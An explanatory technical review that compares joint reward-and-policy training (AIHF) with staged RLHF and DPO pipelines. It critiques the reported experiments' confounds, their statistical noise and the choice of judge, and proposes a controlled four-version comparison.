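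Suppose another reward model gives B and C the same score, so that the three responses score (0, 1, 1). At β = 0.5, its policy earns a true reward of 1.04 at a divergence of 0.39. The policy trained with the accurate reward model at β = 1 earns more and stays closer to π0. Training each method at several values of β and plotting reward against divergence can therefore show which reward model is better. A single average score from each method cannot show whether a higher score comes from a better reward model or from a policy that moved further from π0.

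### Small language models on Anthropic's dialogues

The most direct comparison with a full three-stage pipeline uses Pythia, a family of open language models, and Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each record is a dialogue with two continuations, one of which a crowdworker preferred. For a one-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues used 10,000 preferred continuations as demonstrations and 5,000 pairs as preference data. The scores are averages from Beaver-7B, a reward model for helpfulness released by researchers at Peking University.

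| | Staged | Joint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explicit reward model | RLHF: 0.710 | AIHF: 1.167 | 0.457 |
| Policy trained directly | DPO: 0.463 | Direct AIHF: 0.752 | 0.289 |

Adding the demonstration term raised the score in both rows. Using an explicit reward model raised it in both columns, by 0.247 in the staged runs and by 0.415 in the joint runs. Direct AIHF also scored slightly higher than RLHF.

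If we treat Beaver's scores as Bradley–Terry rewards, a lead of 0.457 corresponds to a 61% chance that a rater prefers the AIHF response to the RLHF response, and a lead of 0.289 corresponds to 57%. These figures are rough because the lead varies from prompt to prompt, and the sigmoid of the average lead is not the average of the sigmoids.

Li and colleagues ran each method three times in the version of the experiment with 10,000 pairs. With three runs per method, a difference between two average scores is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs. The lead of AIHF over RLHF is therefore significant if that standard deviation is below 0.20, and the lead of Direct AIHF over DPO is significant if it is below 0.13. Three runs give only a crude estimate of the standard deviation.

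For the run with 10,000 pairs, Li and colleagues selected the demonstrations using Beaver-7B, which was also the judge. They scored the preferred continuations and kept the 10,000 with the highest scores. The run with 5,000 pairs presumably used the same demonstrations. Anthropic's training set has about 160,000 pairs, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the top 10,000 average about two standard deviations above the mean.

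A reward model that learns to score these demonstrations above the policy's responses is therefore partly learning the judge's preferences. In the staged run, those preferences can influence only the SFT model, because the reward model learns from the crowdworkers' choices alone. In the joint run, they also influence the reward model. The experiment is a fair test of whether the demonstration term can extract information from demonstrations, but a poor test of whether people would prefer the result, because the demonstrations favour the judge's preferences and it is an open question whether the judge agrees with people.

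Each demonstration in this experiment was the preferred continuation from an Anthropic preference pair, filtered by Beaver. A language model wrote both continuations, and the crowdworker only chose between them. The demonstration likelihood overstates what this choice reveals, because the crowdworker saw only one alternative.

The staged baseline also has less data than a developer would have in practice. Li and colleagues discarded the rejected response from each of the 10,000 records. A developer with this dataset would keep both responses and train the staged reward model on 15,000 pairs instead of 5,000. The comparison still simulates a developer who has demonstrations from another source, but those demonstrations would match the preference pairs less closely.

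**Pooling the data predicts a smaller gain.** The earlier variance argument gives a rough idea of how much joint fitting should help when 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs follow one reward. For two responses, the variance is proportional to 1/|D| + 1/|P| for the staged policy and to 4/(|D| + |P|) for a joint policy sharpened to match it. The staged variance divided by the joint variance is therefore

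( |D| + |P| )² / ( 4 |D| |P| ).

This variance ratio is 1 when the datasets are the same size, so joint fitting then has no advantage. For 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs it is 1.125, so the staged policy's standard deviation is only about 6% larger. When one dataset is ten times the size of the other, it is 3.0. The formula supports the abstract's claim that the joint method gains most when the datasets are unbalanced, but two to one is only a slight imbalance, so the lead of 0.457 is unlikely to come from lower variance alone. It more plausibly comes from information that the demonstrations contain and the pairs lack, such as the judge's taste.

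In an experiment with 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 preference pairs, Li and colleagues plotted the judge's score against the number of policy training steps for models of 160 million and one billion parameters. The reward model had 1.4 billion parameters in both cases. They ran AIHF from two starting points: a model fine-tuned on the 10,000 demonstrations, and a model fine-tuned on every preferred continuation in the dataset. RLHF started only from the first model, so the fair comparison is with the AIHF run that also started there. The other AIHF run had the advantage of starting from a model trained on much more text, including the winning responses in the preference data.

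They also state that AIHF can match RLHF with fewer policy steps. However, this count leaves out the reward model updates that AIHF makes between policy steps. RLHF trains its reward model once, before the count begins. Total computing time would be a better measure of the two methods' efficiency.

### Seven billion parameters and six benchmarks

At this size, the demonstrations are about 208,000 UltraChat dialogues and the preference data are about 61,100 UltraFeedback pairs. The policy starts from an SFT version of Mistral 7B. The table gives each model's average over the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

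| Model | Use of demonstrations after SFT | Average |
|---|---|---|
| AIHF | Train the reward model | 64.75 |
| Self-Play AIHF | DPO loss against the policy's own responses | 64.50 |
| Direct AIHF | SFT loss with a small weight | 64.29 |
| DPO | None | 63.19 |
| Zephyr | None | 61.68 |

Li and colleagues present Zephyr as the RLHF baseline. Hugging Face built Zephyr-7B-beta by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then training it with DPO on UltraFeedback, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The comparison at seven billion parameters therefore has no three-stage baseline and cannot show whether joint training beats the pipeline it is meant to replace.

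Zephyr is still useful for judging the noise. The DPO run and Zephyr share a base model, both datasets and a loss function, but their averages differ by 1.51 points. AIHF leads DPO by 1.56 points. Different settings for the same method thus change the average about as much as the demonstration term does. Without error bars or repeated runs, a reader cannot tell how much of the 1.56 points comes from the method.

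More than half of AIHF's lead over DPO comes from TruthfulQA. AIHF's six scores add up to 9.36 points more than DPO's, so the other five tests together account for less than 4.7 points, an average of under one point each. TruthfulQA has 817 of the roughly 28,700 questions in the six tests, fewer than 3%, but it counts for a sixth of the average score. Because the number of questions is limited, each model's average has a standard error of about half a point. The error in a difference between two models is probably smaller, because they answer the same questions, but variation between training runs adds to it. The gaps between the three joint methods, 0.25 and 0.21 points, are too small to rank them.

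Apart from rounding, the Direct AIHF score equals the best result from the three demonstration weights that Li and colleagues tried. If they chose the weight by its score on these same tests, the comparison favours their method. The lead over DPO is 1.10 points with the best weight and 0.66 points averaged over all three.

The tests are a poor match for the purpose of the training. Five are multiple-choice, and the leaderboard scores them from the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers. Only GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution. UltraFeedback's labels rate the quality of whole responses, so a model could get much better at writing the responses they favor without scoring higher on most of these tests. A gain on the tests mainly shows that preference training did not damage the model's knowledge, and that it may have made the model more cautious about common misconceptions.

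### The starting model had already seen the demonstrations

Zeng and colleagues started their demonstration-only experiments from Mistral-7B-SFT-beta, a public checkpoint that Hugging Face fine-tuned on UltraChat and then turned into Zephyr. The dataset sizes that Li and colleagues report match the parts of UltraChat and UltraFeedback that Hugging Face prepared for Zephyr. The demonstrations in the joint objective are therefore almost certainly the same ones already used to train the reference model.

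If the SFT reference already fit the demonstrations perfectly, the demonstration term would add nothing, so the experiment may underestimate what fresh demonstrations could add. But the joint method may also have an advantage, because it has made two passes over the demonstrations while DPO and Zephyr made one. A simple control would give the baselines further SFT on UltraChat before DPO. If that closed the gap, repeated exposure to the demonstrations would explain it without a shared reward.

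At this size, Li and colleagues replaced PPO with best-against-worst DPO on fresh samples. The AIHF run therefore differs from the DPO run in its reward model, its use of demonstrations and its new responses in each round, and the 1.56-point difference between the runs reflects all three changes. Training online DPO with a reward model fitted to UltraFeedback alone would separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of the new samples.

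### Testing the reward model on its own

RewardBench tests the reward model more directly than the leaderboard does, because it needs no policy. The reward model trained on both sources averaged 72.63%, and the one trained on preference pairs alone averaged 71.15%.

The gain was in the reasoning category, which pairs correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems with faulty ones. RewardBench also has categories for ordinary chat, harder chat items with a misleadingly attractive wrong answer, and safety. If the average weights the four categories equally and the other three scores did not change, reasoning improved by about six points. That would be a useful gain in one area, but it is weaker evidence that demonstrations make the reward a better guide to what people prefer, because a mathematical solution is correct or incorrect whatever raters think of its style.

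The lead of 1.48 points is also small for a benchmark of this size. RewardBench has 2,985 items spread unevenly over the categories, and at an accuracy near 71%, the standard error of one model's average is about one point. The error in the difference may be smaller because both models score the same items. Still, only repeated training runs would show how much of the lead is due to chance.

The amount of training is another possible explanation. The artificial pairs built from demonstrations enlarged the joint reward model's training set. If it used all the demonstrations, it had 4.4 times as many pairs as the other reward model. A control with the same number of artificial pairs from another source would show whether the demonstrations themselves matter or only the extra training does.

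### What each stage changes

The joint method would add little if the preference stage already corrected SFT's errors. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's expressed values change during each stage. They used 550 questions that call for a judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At many points in training, they sampled five answers to each question, and GPT-4o classified each as supporting, neutral towards or opposing the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

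SFT changed the models' answers quickly. The experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with three to eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on two datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions. Training the three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. The model's position therefore depended largely on the demonstrations.

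Training then continued on UltraFeedback with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token. The table shows how the probabilities of a supportive answer and a neutral answer changed.

| Topic | PPO: support / neutral | DPO: support / neutral | SimPO: support / neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / −0.05 | +0.07 / −0.13 | +0.11 / −0.10 |
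| Immigration | +0.11 / −0.10 | +0.02 / −0.12 | +0.18 / −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.20 / −0.18 | +0.01 / −0.10 | +0.27 / −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That fits most of the table, but PPO and SimPO changed the answers on climate change more than Alpaca had changed those on immigration. Their general finding, that preference training rarely realigns the values set by SFT, allows for such exceptions.

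Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses in standard preference datasets usually take the same position. Such pairs contain no information about that feature's weight, as in the linear reward model. The joint method learns the weight from the demonstrations, and the staged pipeline inherits the position through its SFT reference. Both methods should therefore end up with roughly the demonstrators' position, so the joint method has no obvious advantage on this feature. It would have one only if the demonstrations and the pairs both carried information about the same feature.

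Bhatia and colleagues also built a synthetic dataset in which the two responses in each pair do take different positions. Preference training on this dataset changed the model's values, and different algorithms produced different outcomes from the same pairs. A difference in results between AIHF and DPO therefore cannot be attributed to the demonstrations when the training algorithm differs too. The study did not test a joint method, and it measured the model's positions rather than the quality of its answers, so it can help in designing a comparison but cannot be used to evaluate AIHF.

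### Independent evidence

As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of the results by Li and colleagues, and no comparison of joint and staged training on a model larger than seven billion parameters. This is hard to confirm, and a replication could be part of a larger study under another name. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues repeats and extends the favourable results, but it is not independent of the original paper.

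A later study by Wiliński and colleagues describes AIHF as related work, but none of the methods in its main experiments trains on human preference pairs, so those experiments do not compare joint with staged training. The study is a better model for reporting, however, because it counted a tie when the judge's verdict changed with the order of the two responses and published intervals for its pooled win rates.

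### A fair comparison

The experiments so far change the data available to the reward model, the number of times it trains, the policy algorithm and the starting model all at once. A fair test would change them one at a time. Four versions of training that share a starting model and policy algorithm would be enough to separate the main effects.

| Version | Data for the reward model | Reward model trains |
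|---|---|---|
| Standard staged | Preference pairs | Once |
| Staged with shared data | Preference pairs, and demonstrations preferred to samples from the SFT model | Once |
| Joint | Preference pairs, and demonstrations preferred to samples from the current policy | In every round |
| Demonstrations only | Demonstrations preferred to samples from the current policy | In every round |

The difference between the two staged versions measures what the demonstrations add to the reward. The difference between the joint version and the staged version with shared data measures what alternation adds. If these two perform equally well, a developer can keep the simpler pipeline and add pairs to the reward model's training set. The demonstrations-only version shows whether the preference pairs contribute anything.

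Staged training with shared data is a serious competitor to joint training. The AIHF reward model tested on RewardBench came from a single round of this staged training, so its 1.48-point lead is evidence for sharing data but not for alternation.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* is a precedent for the version with demonstrations only. Zeng and colleagues began with SFT of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on generated demonstrations. They then repeatedly updated the reward model, using preference pairs built from the demonstrations, and the policy, using PPO. The win rate rose from 24% for the SFT model to 33% after these repeated updates, but this result does not show what a single round of reward training would achieve. The demonstrations imitated a larger language model trained with RLHF, so they indirectly reflected human preferences, and ordinary demonstrations might help less.

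**The same starting model, compute and tuning.** All versions should start from one SFT model, and the test should run twice, once with demonstrations that the SFT model has already seen and once with new ones from the same source. The model can learn more from the demonstration term in the second case. Each version should have the same amount of computing time, including text generation and reward updates as well as policy steps. Each should also try the same number of settings, chosen on validation prompts that do not appear in the final test. The joint method has an extra hyperparameter, the demonstration weight, so without this limit it could try more settings and have more chances of a lucky run.

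**Matched divergence.** The staged policy is sharper at a given β, so an experimenter should train each version at several values of β and compare scores at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The divergence has to use the same reference model for every version, because distances from different references are not comparable.

**Human judges.** The judge should have had no part in selecting or labelling the training data, so Beaver-7B should not judge policies trained on demonstrations it picked. People from the same group that labelled the preference pairs would be the best choice, with a length correction like the one Stiennon and colleagues used. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% at the 5% significance level requires about 800 comparisons without ties, and a win rate of 53% requires about 2,200. Differences this small are realistic, because in the earlier calculation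 with two responses, raters chose the staged policy's answer over an unsharpened joint policy's 53% of the time.

Repeating training runs matters as much as using many judges, because thousands of comparisons between two individual models cannot show whether a new run would give the same winner. To be statistically significant, a difference between versions has to exceed about 2.3 standard deviations of the run-to-run variation with three runs per version, but only about 1.5 with five.

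Testing the claim that joint training helps most with unbalanced data requires experiments at several ratios of demonstrations to preference pairs. An experimenter could keep the total at 22,000 items and vary the split. If both datasets follow one reward, the variance formula for two responses gives a prediction for each split.

| Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Staged variance divided by joint variance |
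|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 3.0 |
| 16,500 | 5,500 | 1.3 |
| 11,000 | 11,000 | 1.0 |
| 5,500 | 16,500 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 3.0 |

The joint method's predicted advantage disappears when there are as many demonstrations as pairs, and grows as either outnumbers the other. If the joint method beats both staged versions by the same margin in every row, something other than pooling is responsible. If it wins only when demonstrations are plentiful, they probably contain information that the pairs lack, or match the judge's taste better than the pairs do. Demonstrations typically cost more than pairs, so a developer with a limited budget would want a second sweep at equal cost. If a demonstration costs five times as much as a pair, the 20,000 demonstrations in the top row would cost as much as 100,000 pairs, and a staged pipeline with that many pairs might beat every version in the table.
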